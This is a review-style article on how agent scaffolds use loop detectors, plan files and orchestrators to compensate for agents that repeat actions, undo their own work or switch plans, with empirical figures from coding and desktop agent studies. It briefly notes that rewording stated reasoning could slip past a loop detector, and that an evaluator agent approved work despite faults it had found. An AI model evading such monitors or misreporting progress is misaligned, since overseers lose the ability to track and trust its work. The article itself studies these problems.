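# Loop detection and explicit plans in agent scaffolds as substitutes for coherent preferences

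## Agents, scaffolds, loops and coherent preferences

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by searching files, running commands, editing code and using the results to choose its next action. It can do this only through a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. This is the software that feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and decides when it continues or stops. Scaffolds for long tasks now often include parts that detect repeated actions, store a plan in a file and return it to the model during the work, or check progress from outside the model. With this support, an agent can finish a job on which the same model would otherwise repeat itself, undo its own work or keep changing its plan.

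Training can also penalize such waste, and a model may learn from this to stop going in circles. It is an open question what the model learns when the scaffold prevents the waste first.

### A coding episode that goes in circles

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had to fix how Django, a Python web framework, read dates with two-digit years. The old code put every year below 70 in the 2000s and all others in the 1900s. The correct fix compares the year with the current one and moves it back a century if it would otherwise be more than fifty years ahead.

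The agent found the right file. At turn 22 it replaced the year rule with code that extracted the month and day, which was the wrong approach. At turn 28 it reverted that edit and restructured the year parsing, but left out the century rule. Two more replacements, at turns 34 and 42, failed because the agent told the editing tool to find text that its earlier edits had already changed. It then gave up on the file, and its final patch changed part of Django's database migration code, which is unrelated to the fault.

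An episode is one attempt of this kind, from first action to last. In this episode, the agent started three approaches, but none became a working repair. This is an example of plan thrashing, which means switching between plans so often that none is finished.

The change at turn 28 also comes close to self-undoing, the reversal of one's own earlier work without new evidence against it. But the first edit was wrong, so dropping it may have been sensible. Kim and colleagues give a clearer case from another Django repair, by an agent using Qwen3-32B. At turn 34 the agent wrote a patch identical to the official one, which passes the full test suite. Fourteen turns later it made the same repair again over a larger stretch of code, deleting a neighbouring line that the program needed. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the error.

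Agents also repeat themselves in a simpler way, through looping actions, which are repeated tool calls that return the same observation as before and so add no information. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, and got the same coordinates each time.

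### How common the failures are

Coding agents built on models from 2026 still repeat themselves in a minority of runs. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, examined 2,500 coding runs with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 under three scaffolds. In 10.1% of the runs, the agent issued the same search query at least twice within ten actions. In 6.0%, it read a file, made an edit that failed or that it later reversed, and then read the file again. Both patterns were somewhat more common in failed runs, but also on hard tasks, so they may not have caused the failures.

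The share is larger among runs that go wrong late. Kim and colleagues studied 914 failures in which the agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. In 29.1% of them, the agent had tried at least three edits on the right file and none had survived. In another 10.6%, it had written something close to the correct repair and then spoiled it. These figures count edits rather than plans, so the first is only a proxy for plan thrashing.

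Self-undoing can be measured exactly in code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) counts the code elements that an agent deletes and then restores in a later turn. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) applies a similar check to agents that improve a program over many rounds. Across 121 runs, a median of about 30% of the lines that the agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and the rate grew over the run in 118 of them. That is a large share, though some of it may be reasonable, since a search through variants can rightly return to an old one.

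Newer models do better on at least some of this. The original study of SWE-agent, a scaffold for coding, found loops of failed edits in 23.4% of cases with GPT-4, while *RepoLaunch* (2026) puts the share below 4% for the more recent models it tested. The best current agents can keep working toward a goal for hours. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tracks agents as they build browser games, with around a thousand model calls per build. On large tasks, the share of sampled operations in which gpt-6.1-sol followed its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, though all the sampled operations still served the goal. Nearly all the off-plan work was useful in this way, and it typically consisted of additions approved after the agent had written the plan.

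But this record comes from a model and a scaffold together, so we cannot tell from a steady run alone how much of the steadiness comes from the model.

### Model, scaffold and policy

The model is the neural network, which assigns probabilities to what comes next in a given text. Its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, stay fixed while it works. Everything else in the agent belongs to the scaffold. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the change. Without a scaffold, the model would have to keep the layout of the code, the project's conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. A scaffold can supply stored project notes, order the steps, validate the outputs and handle failures without any change to the model.

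Training changes the model's policy, which is its tendency to choose each action in each situation. The policy is like a very long table that is implicit in the weights. For the situation "the edit has just failed because the text was not found", the table might give a 60% chance of rereading the file, 25% of trying the same edit again and 15% of dropping the approach.

The scaffold also affects an agent's choices. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, treat the scaffold as a translator that turns the situation into text for the model, then turns the model's output into an action and executes it. Different outputs can lead to the same action, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that the scaffold would translate into it. A model with fixed weights can therefore have different tendencies under a scaffold that presents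 the same situation differently.

### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or a person gives the attempt a score, called the reward. For a coding task, the reward may be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the date repair and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the six failures are 0.25 below. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actions in the successful attempts become a little more likely in the situations where they occurred, and those in the failures a little less likely. The algorithm repeats this over many tasks. Methods differ in the details, but several common ones are based on comparing rewards with an average.

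A reward for finishing the task comes once per episode and applies to useful and useless actions alike. If a successful attempt contained a pointless repeated search, that search also becomes slightly more likely. If episodes with loops fail more often than episodes without them, the policy will move away from looping, but only over many attempts. If looping doesn't affect the score, this kind of reward won't train the model to stop.

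Training pressure is the push a loss or reward gives the policy toward or away from a behaviour. A loss is the quantity that training is designed to reduce, and it can exert this pressure without any reward for finishing the task, for instance when a researcher marks one action as better than another. The strength of the pressure depends on the training episodes, which the scaffold helps shape.

### Coherent preferences

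The idea that going in circles is a defect of preferences comes from decision theory. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates it with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. The person ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Each choice followed the person's preferences, yet keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

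Preferences are coherent if they contain no cycles and do not lead an agent to pay for returning to where it began. The requirement leaves the content of the preferences open. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings will do. (Philosophers call the series of trades a money pump, and some hold that a person who sticks to a plan can escape it without giving up the cycle.)

Cyclic preferences can waste time as well as money. In an example by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so spends a lot of time taking taxis between them. A coding agent can waste steps in the same way. Suppose it favors design B when A is half built, C when B is half built, and A when C is half built. If each switch takes ten steps, the agent is back at design A after thirty steps and has made no progress. A short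 task may end before a second switch, but a long one leaves room for many, and each switch uses up some of the agent's limited steps.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different ideas. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its core business. Most of the effort can cancel out even if the executives don't sabotage one another.

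On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B took an average of 10.5 more actions in episodes with loops than in episodes without them. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of the looping episodes failed, against 12% of the rest. Hard tasks may well cause both the loops and the failures, so the gap is an upper limit on the harm from looping. Kim and colleagues found that thrashing rises from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. This is also hard to interpret, because long runs give an agent more chances to thrash and thrashing makes runs longer.

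Agents sometimes loop because they have lost the record of what they did, so looping alone doesn't show that an agent has cyclic preferences. Chen and colleagues took 300 points in CodeGym episodes and sampled the model's next action with and without the record of its latest tool call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it, which looks like forgetting. Kim, Chen and their colleagues write about spoiled edits and repeated calls, and inferring incoherent preferences from these needs a separate argument.

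### The question about training

Incoherent preferences put an agent at a disadvantage, which gives the agent or its builder a reason to make them coherent. AI Impacts calls this a "coherence pressure" but cautions that it may often be too weak to matter. The pressure can change an agent from within only if the agent can detect the problem, can alter its own preferences, stands to lose enough for the problem to deserve attention, and treats the loss as a reason to become coherent. Similar conditions can apply when the change comes from outsiders with power over the agent, such as its creators.

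AI Impacts does not discuss scaffolds, but the condition about the size of the loss also applies to them. In reinforcement learning, the loss is a lower reward. A scaffold reduces this loss when it stops a loop after the second repeat or returns the agent to its plan after a detour.

Loop detection can stop an agent from repeating calls without making the model less likely to propose them. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, their untrained Qwen3-8B still proposed calls it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The experiment held the weights fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model were trained with the blocker in place.

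If a scaffold prevents the waste that incoherence would cause, does training still push the model toward coherence? There are four main answers, and some of them can be true together.

- Outside checks weaken the training pressure, because they remove the losses from which the model would have learned.
- A repetition detector, the part of a scaffold that flags repeated actions, can strengthen the pressure, because each flag can count against the model in training.
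- Training with stable plans leads to reliance, meaning good behaviour that fails when the support is missing or different.
- Training leads to absorption, meaning that the model learns the good behaviour with the scaffold's support and keeps it after the support is gone.

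## How repetition detectors work and how much looping they stop

A repetition detector monitors the log of an episode for actions the agent has already taken. When it finds a repeat, the scaffold can warn the model, refuse the call or end the run, all without changing the model's weights. Whether the detector can substitute for coherent preferences depends on what it counts as a repeat and on what the model does after the scaffold intervenes.

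### A formal definition of looping

Chen and colleagues give an exact definition. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t and oₜ the observation it returns. A function κ (kappa) rewrites each call in a standard form, so that stray spaces or a different order of arguments don't make identical calls look different. The rewritten call and its observation together form the signature of the step:

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

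Step t is a looping action, written sₜ = 1, if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, and otherwise sₜ = 0. The observations must match byte for byte. An episode loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of episodes that loop.

Here is an invented episode in which an agent repairs a date function.

| Step | Call | Observation | Looping action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "parse_date" | dates.py, line 40 | No |
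| 2 | Run the tests | 3 failures | No |
| 3 | Search for "parse_date", with an extra space in the call | dates.py, line 40 | Yes, it matches step 1 |
| 4 | Edit dates.py | Edit applied | No |
| 5 | Run the tests | 1 failure | No, the observation is new |
| 6 | Run the tests | 1 failure | Yes, it matches step 5 |

Two of the six steps are looping actions. The signature includes the observation because repeating a command can give the agent new information it needs. Step 5 runs the same command as step 2, for example, but the edit in between has changed the outcome.

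The definition is strict, since an episode counts as looping if any step repeats an earlier one. This suits a researcher who measures loops afterwards. A detector in a working product interrupts the user's task when it fires, so its designers usually require more evidence than a single repeat.

### What working detectors compare

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a detector that is on by default. Crush and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that run in a terminal. Crush's rule comes from its source file *loop_detection.go* as of March 2026, and the Gemini CLI values come from a code change made that month, *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026). OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, offers a detector in its agent software, but it is off by default. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) built a detector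 for agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots.

| Detector | What has to match | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Tool, content of the call, the model's stated reasoning, and result | After 4 matching steps, 3 repeats of an action that ends in an error, or 6 cycles of alternation between two steps |
| Crush's *loop_detection.go* | All calls, inputs and results in a step | When one signature appears more than 5 times in the last 10 steps |
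| Gemini CLI after SandyTao520's change | Identical calls, then a model's judgement of recent turns | Model check from turn 40, by default every 10 turns |
| OpenRouter | Tool and inputs | At thresholds the developer sets |
| Lee and Choi | Kind of action and place on the screen, or the text typed | After 3 matching actions within a short window, or a repeated cycle of 2 to 4 actions |

Which loops a detector catches depends on how it counts repeats. Suppose an agent alternates between calls A and B and gets the same two results every time. OpenHands has a rule for this case. Crush misses it, because the last ten steps always hold five As and five Bs, and its rule requires more than five of one. Now suppose the agent makes call A three times, then B once, and starts over. OpenHands' rule for repeated calls, as Chen and colleagues describe it, requires four repeats in a row, and this agent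 never gets past three. Crush flags this loop, because any ten steps contain at least seven As.

OpenRouter counts repeated identical calls separately for each tool. Calling another tool doesn't reset the count, but changing the inputs does, so an agent that kept alternating between two files with the same read tool would never build up a count. Five identical calls in a single turn count as one, because the model had not yet seen a result when it sent them. OpenHands compares the reasoning that accompanies an action as well as the action itself, so an agent that rewords its reasoning before each identical command could avoid detection.

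Gemini CLI adds a language model that checks the recent turns for signs that the agent is stuck. This can catch loops that no exact rule describes, but it also makes mistakes. An earlier version flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files, because the model's input didn't include the user's request for that repetition. SandyTao520 added the request to the input, instructed the model to compare file paths and line numbers, and moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40. The default gap between checks rose from 3 turns to 10.

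Repeated clicks are harder to detect, because two clicks on the same button can land on different points. Lee and Choi treat clicks of the same type as equal if they fall within a tolerance of 80 in screen coordinates. The tolerance may not be necessary, since the agent's success rate was no lower when they set it to zero. Typed text must match exactly, while scrolling and waiting match by type alone. These rules are deliberately broad, so the scaffold treats a match only as a possible loop. It then gives the agent's own model the screenshot and the recent actions, but not the evidence from the rules, and intervenes only if the model also finds a loop.

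### What the scaffold does after a flag

The mildest response is a message to the model. Gemini CLI prompts the model to step back at the first detection and makes a hard stop at the second, according to a comment in *loop_guard.rs*, a file in the code of koda_core, a smaller agent modelled on Gemini CLI. According to the same comment, Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, have no loop detection and rely on the model. This is an outsider's account and may be out of date.

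OpenClaw, an open-source agent, first warns about a repeated pattern, then suppresses it if it persists, and finally blocks the next round of tool calls. This general detector is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *loop detection* page, a narrower guard is normally on. After the scaffold has compressed the agent's history, this guard aborts the run if the agent repeats a call and gets the same result.

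When a streak reaches the chosen threshold, OpenRouter can instead notify the model of the loop and run the next turn on a stronger model, then return to the cheaper one. The developer can cap how often this happens in a conversation, after which the software uses weaker interventions. OpenRouter also warns against blocking a call without ever stopping the run, because the model can keep retrying the blocked call until some other limit ends the episode.

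That other limit is usually a maximum number of turns. It is the crudest control, but it also covers loops that the scaffold itself creates. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for paths that could call a model or tool forever, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested a web search, added each exchange to the history, and had no other stopping condition. Common frameworks offer turn limits, but developers sometimes leave them out or place them where they don't cover the loop.

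### Harmless repeats

Polling, or repeatedly checking whether something has finished, is the standard example of repetition that a detector should allow. An agent that starts a ten-minute build and checks it once a minute may read "still running" nine times. Under the formal definition, eight of those checks are looping actions, even though the agent is right to wait. The code change that introduced OpenClaw's detector, *feat: add configurable tool loop detection*, has a separate rule for polling without progress and sets high thresholds of 10 for a warning, 20 for the critical level and 30 for a general cut-off. OpenRouter lets developers exempt tools that repeat harmlessly.

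A detector that ignores results makes this error more often. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B, 24.9% of steps repeated an earlier call and got the same observation, while another 10.6% repeated a call and got a new observation. A detector that compared only the calls would have misjudged about three in ten of these repeats.

Intervening too early can also reduce the benefit of loop detection. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, Lee and Choi found that their loop recovery raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.8% to 34.8%. When they lowered the minimum number of repeats needed to trigger recovery from three to two, success fell to 33.0%. They suggest that the more sensitive setting interrupts legitimate repetition. Some other settings in the same test did better than the standard one, so differences of a point or two may be partly chance.

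Loosening the match so that similar calls count as repeats doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, where the agent uses the same tool with different arguments and either gets an identical observation or has changed the arguments only slightly. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B made such calls in 75.7% of tasks. These calls look like ordinary searching, and they were more common in the tasks it solved, whereas exact loops were more common in the tasks it failed.

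### Cycles that exact matching misses

Small variations can hide a loop. A model that puts a new timestamp into each call never makes the same call twice, and a test program that prints its running time gives a slightly different observation each time. OpenRouter handles the timestamp problem with a setting that specifies which inputs matter for each tool.

A cycle of different edits that ends where it began is harder to detect. For example, an agent might adjust a timeout in a configuration file. Each letter in the last column stands for a fingerprint of the project, a short code computed from the contents of all its files.

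| Edit | Call | Timeout afterwards | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 30 seconds | P |
| 1 | Replace 30 with 60 | 60 seconds | Q |
| 2 | Replace 60 with 45 | 45 seconds | R |
| 3 | Replace 45 with 30 | 30 seconds | P |

When an agent makes three different edits in a cycle, no two calls match on the first pass, so none counts as a looping action under the formal definition. If the agent repeats the cycle, its fourth edit matches its first, but most of the working detectors still miss the loop. OpenHands checks for one step repeated in a row or two steps alternating, and this cycle has three. Crush checks a window of ten steps, where each edit can appear at most four times, too few to trigger it. OpenRouter's streak resets whenever the input changes, which here happens at every step.

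A scaffold that compared fingerprints would detect the return to P at the third edit. This check comes closer than call matching to the idea of coherent preferences, because it detects when an agent has used steps to get back to where it started. But an agent can have good reason to return to an earlier state. If it ran the tests after each edit and 30 seconds worked best, it came back with evidence it didn't have before. A useful detector would therefore have to take into account what the agent learned before returning. It would also need to exclude logs and temporary files from the fingerprint, or no two states would ever match.

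*TIDE* (2026) compares states to detect loops in agents across five test environments, including block-stacking puzzles and a simulated online shop. It defines a cycle as a path that leaves a state and returns to the same state, with no smaller cycle inside it. An action that leaves the state unchanged is a cycle of length one. A cycle counts as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats it with the same actions and states. The loop ratio is the number of actions in these repeated cycles divided by the total number of actions.

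In the timeout example, one round gives a loop ratio of zero. Two identical rounds give 3 out of 6, or 50%, because only the second round counts. This rule treats a first return as exploration, so it does not record self-undoing that happens only once. Because the actions must also match, ordinary reading does not count as looping. Opening ten different files in a row leaves the project unchanged, but each is a different cycle.

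### How often agents repeat themselves

Measured this way, small models loop heavily, while most large ones hardly loop at all. Among the 17 models *TIDE* covers, Mistral-7B had loop ratios of 51.0% in the block-stacking puzzles and 63.3% in FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0.2% or below in all five environments. But greater size doesn't always prevent looping. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 9.5% on simulated household tasks, and in FrozenLake the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruction model looped slightly more than the 4-billion one (37.7% against 32.0%).

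Chen and colleagues report loop rates that look much higher. On CodeGym with the full history, the rates range from 21.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen3-32B at 26.0%. Much of the difference arises because a single repeat marks the whole episode as looping, so a model can have a high loop rate and still waste few steps. Qwen3-8B looped in 28.6% of these episodes, but only 6.6% of its actions were looping actions.

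Government AI institutes also found repetition in cybersecurity tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two open models, labeled E and F, that had to find hidden strings by breaking into or decoding files. In 28.9% of runs with model E and 12.4% with model F, the agent made the same call with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row. The count includes repeated calls regardless of what they returned, so some may be polling.

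Seah and colleagues also compared the wording of consecutive reasoning steps. In 55.3% of model E's runs, two consecutive steps overlapped by more than 75%, compared with 3.6% of model F's. One agent announced turn after turn that it was giving up. On the harder set of tasks, model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures, and doubling the allowance hardly raised its success rate. A detector that ended such runs early would probably have saved a lot of computation while losing few solved tasks.

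On Lee and Choi's desktop tasks, the two Qwen3-VL models repeated their previous action in about 30% of steps, while OpenCUA-7B did so in 7.1%. OpenCUA-7B more often failed by declaring the task complete too early, so a model that rarely repeats itself can still show poor persistence.

### What happens when the scaffold intervenes

Chen and colleagues tested several controls on Qwen3-8B without training it. The agent had 300 CodeGym tasks, with at most 30 turns for each. The scaffold summarized the agent's history as it grew, and this summarizing itself makes loops more frequent. The blocker acts on any exact duplicate. The other three controls in the table act only after a detector finds that the agent is stuck. One has the model criticize its own behaviour before it acts, another ends the episode, and the third gives the model a reminder.

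| Control | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% (attempted repeats) | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Reflection | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| Stopping | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |
| Reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |

The loop rate is a poor measure of the last three controls because an episode counts as looping from its first repeat, and a detector that waits for repetition can only fire after that. Stopping the run then can shorten a long loop without changing the loop rate. The number of steps is a better measure. Reflection and reminders barely reduced it, while stopping the run cut about two steps per task. With 300 tasks and one run for each control, the differences in tasks solved could easily be due to chance.

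The blocker prevents repeated calls from running, and the loop rate fell to 5.7% when counting only the calls that reached the environment. But the model still proposed repeats in about seven tasks out of ten, as it did without the blocker, and the average number of proposed repeats per task fell only from 5.29 to 4.77. The blocker saved no model computation, because the model still had to generate each refused call in full. Training the model on its own loops, as Chen and colleagues did, reduced the share of tasks with proposed repeats to 13.6%.

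So the blocker changed the agent's actions but not its policy. It also didn't noticeably raise the success rate, which makes sense because blocking a useless action doesn't supply a useful one. Fewer loops don't always mean better results. Chen and colleagues made the model's word choice more random and, separately, penalized repeated words. These changes raised the loop rate to 63.3% and 65.7%, yet the agent solved about 29% of the tasks, more than with any control in the table.

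A scaffold can also look for a replacement action. When Lee and Choi confirm a loop, they sample four further actions from the same model, discard those that match the loop, and let the model choose among the rest. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, all four samples differed in 47.7% of these cases and were identical in only 8.4%. Most of the variety was in details such as where to click, but it shows that the policy often gives some probability to an action that would break the loop. The modest gain for Qwen3-VL-8B, about two percentage points, came from this method alone. A written warning worked less well. After receiving one, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time.

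Sampling again doesn't change the weights, so the model remains just as likely to propose the repeat in similar situations, and the scaffold has to keep correcting it. In Lee and Choi's runs with the larger Qwen3-VL model, loop recovery was used at 26.6% of all steps.

These results concern small models. Chen and colleagues tested the run-time controls on no model larger than Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Lee and Choi think that small models often can't turn criticism into a different action, and they write that such feedback works well with large proprietary models. A reminder that has almost no effect on Qwen3-8B may therefore be enough to get a leading model out of a loop.

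## How plan files, memory and orchestrators keep an agent on course

A repetition detector can stop a useless step, but the agent still has to find a useful one, so many scaffolds also guide it with a plan file or an orchestrator. A plan file holds a plan, task list or progress log that the scaffold stores outside the model and feeds back to it during the task. An orchestrator is a program or second model that assigns steps, checks progress and requests a new plan when the old one fails. Either can keep the agent working on one design even if the model alone would favor a different one every ten steps.

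The simplest version is a to-do list that the agent keeps while it works. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for one. For any task of about three steps or more, the agent must begin by listing the steps with a planning tool. It marks exactly one step as in progress, marks each step completed when it is done, and adds new steps as it discovers them. The scaffold shows the model the current list before every turn and inserts a reminder if the agent starts without a plan.

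### Anthropic's feature list

Some jobs outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The scaffold can then start a new session, but that session has no memory of the last one. Anthropic published a design for this problem in November 2025. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by Prabaker and Wilson (2026) about their work at the company, explains how the design operates.

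The first session, called the initializer, turns a short request such as "build a Slack clone" into a set of files. The most important is a feature list in JSON. Each entry describes one feature, lists the steps for testing it, and records whether it passes. The initializer also creates a progress log, a script that starts the application, and a Git repository to store successive versions of the code.

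Every later session begins with an empty context and follows the same procedure:

1. Find the working directory and read the progress log.
2. Run the setup script and a quick test, so that work starts from an application that runs.
3. Choose exactly one feature that does not yet pass.
4. Build the feature and try it out in an automated browser.
5. If it works, save the code to Git and mark the feature as passing.
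6. If unfinished features remain, hand over to a new session.

For a chat application, one entry might require the agent to open a channel, send a message, check that it appears, then reload the page and check that it is still there. The entry is marked as failing at first, and it stays that way if the agent has only put a message box on the screen.

This procedure helps reduce wasted work. An agent that may choose only one feature is less likely to leave three half built. Once a feature passes, it is no longer a candidate in step 3, so the agent has less reason to redo it in a later session. The quick test in step 2 can also reveal that an earlier session broke something.

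But the model can still disregard these files. Anthropic chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON list than a Markdown one, though a model could still rewrite either. A plan can also keep an agent consistently following a bad decision. Wilson notes that the initializer could list hundreds of features, and later sessions then had to carry out its design mistakes.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

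In 2026 Anthropic described a design with three agents, each with its own instructions. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, leaving out detailed technical choices because an early error in them would affect everything built on them. The generator builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and grades each sprint.

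Before a sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The generator then writes the code. If the result falls below the threshold on any of the evaluator's criteria, such as functionality or code quality, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

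Anthropic compared this arrangement with a single agent by giving both the same request, for a program that makes retro video games, and running both on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent produced a plausible-looking application, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced a working game with some flaws, at more than 20 times the cost. Their planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the level editor alone contained 27 criteria. Anthropic ran each setup only once, so the comparison demonstrates the design but doesn't show how much it usually helps.

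The evaluator also needed several rounds of correction, because in early runs it identified real faults and then approved the work anyway. Anthropic's engineer read the logs, found where the evaluator's judgement differed from his own, and rewrote its instructions. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of its own work.

Outside feedback can also lead an agent to change its plan. In related experiments on web design, the generator had to decide after each evaluation whether to refine its current design or try a different one. For a Dutch art museum's site, it produced a polished page by the ninth round, then scrapped it in the tenth and built a three-dimensional gallery. The switch was not obviously wasteful, because the generator already had a finished page and a critique of it, but it would count toward plan thrashing if thrashing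 were measured by the number of abandoned designs.

### Magentic-One's control loop

An orchestrator can check progress after every step instead of waiting until the work is finished. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal et al., 2024) describes an early design of this kind from Microsoft, in which the orchestrator directs four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The system mainly used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models.

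The control loop has two levels. At the outer level, the orchestrator writes a task ledger, which contains the known facts, the facts it must look up or work out, some educated guesses, and a step-by-step plan. The plan serves as a hint, and the agents do not have to follow it exactly. At the inner level, the orchestrator answers five questions before each step, and the answers form the progress ledger:

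- Is the request complete?
- Is the team looping or repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

A stall counter connects the two levels. It goes up by one whenever the orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. In the experiments, the orchestrator kept assigning steps while the counter was at 2 or below. Here is an invented run in which the team has to find a museum's opening hours.

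| Step | Result | Looping? | Progress? | Stall counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the museum | Finds its website | No | Yes | 0 |
| Open the hours page | Page fails to load | No | No | 1 |
| Open the same page | Page fails to load | Yes | No | 2 |
| Open the same page | Page fails to load | Yes | No | 3, so a new plan |

When the counter passes 2, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop. It considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently, then updates the task ledger and revises the plan. Here, the revised plan might be to look for the hours on a map service. All the agents clear their contexts before they start on the new plan.

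Fourney and colleagues tested the orchestrator on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. They replaced it with a simpler one that only chose which agent went next, and performance fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked the ledgers, the plan, the loop check and the written instructions, so the test does not show how much the stall counter contributed.

Even the full system often got stuck. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the faults in its logs, and the most common label was for repeated unproductive actions, such as repeating the same failed web search. The orchestrator checked at every step whether the team was looping, but this did not prevent the problem.

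### How a stall counter can cause thrashing

A badly set counter could make an agent switch plans too often. This is an inference from the design, because Fourney and colleagues report no measurements of it.

Suppose every workable plan needs four steps of preparation before it produces anything the orchestrator counts as progress. With the threshold at 2, the counter reaches 3 on the third step and the orchestrator orders a new plan. Each new plan ends the same way, so after thirty steps the team has started ten plans and finished none. This is plan thrashing, and the scaffold would cause it even if the model would have kept to the first plan. Clearing the contexts adds to the waste, because the agents lose any details of the preparation that aren't in the ledger.

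With a threshold of 4, the agent would keep these plans, but it would also stick with a hopeless plan for five steps instead of three. In setting the threshold, the designer is in effect choosing how much evidence against a plan the agent needs before it switches.

If progress never lowers the counter, three isolated setbacks in a long, mostly successful task will trigger a new plan. An orchestrator that fails to detect slow progress will also switch plans too early, whatever the threshold.

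### Taking the record out of the model's hands

Some newer systems rely less on a model's judgement of its own progress. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses an orchestrator in the style of Magentic-One to work out value-added tax, but implements it as ordinary code. The code assigns subtasks in a fixed dependency order and retries a failed subtask up to a set limit, after which it marks the case as failed. Because the orchestrator never makes a new plan, it cannot switch back and forth between plans. It can work without replanning only because the designers know in advance which subtasks a tax case requires.

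*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a task ledger for agents that do mathematical research. Each entry has an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Automated checks ensure that every pending task has an owner. The fixed fields are meant to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), which concerns agents that improve programs, has a stricter rule. The host program changes a task's status only in response to events it observes, never because an agent reports something. When an agent stops work on a task, the host program checks the log of attempts and marks the task as completed if the log contains a successful attempt, and as failed otherwise. In Anthropic's November 2025 design, by contrast, the session that builds a feature also marks it as passing.

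### How long a plan affects the model

An accurate plan helps only if the model uses it. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measured how much an earlier plan affects a model's internal state as it works. The agents performed simulated household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere else. Before the second action, the scaffold prompted the agent to write a step-by-step plan.

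Mehta and Datta then replayed each episode through the same model, with the same actions and observations but without the request for a plan and the answer. Just before each action, they compared the model's hidden states in the two versions. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes internally, in this case 8,192 numbers per layer for Llama-3.1-70B. If a is the hidden state with the plan and b the one without it, then

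contrast = 1 − cos(a, b)

The contrast is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Before the plan, when the two versions were identical, the contrast was below 10⁻⁸.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast over 80 tasks and 15 layers fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

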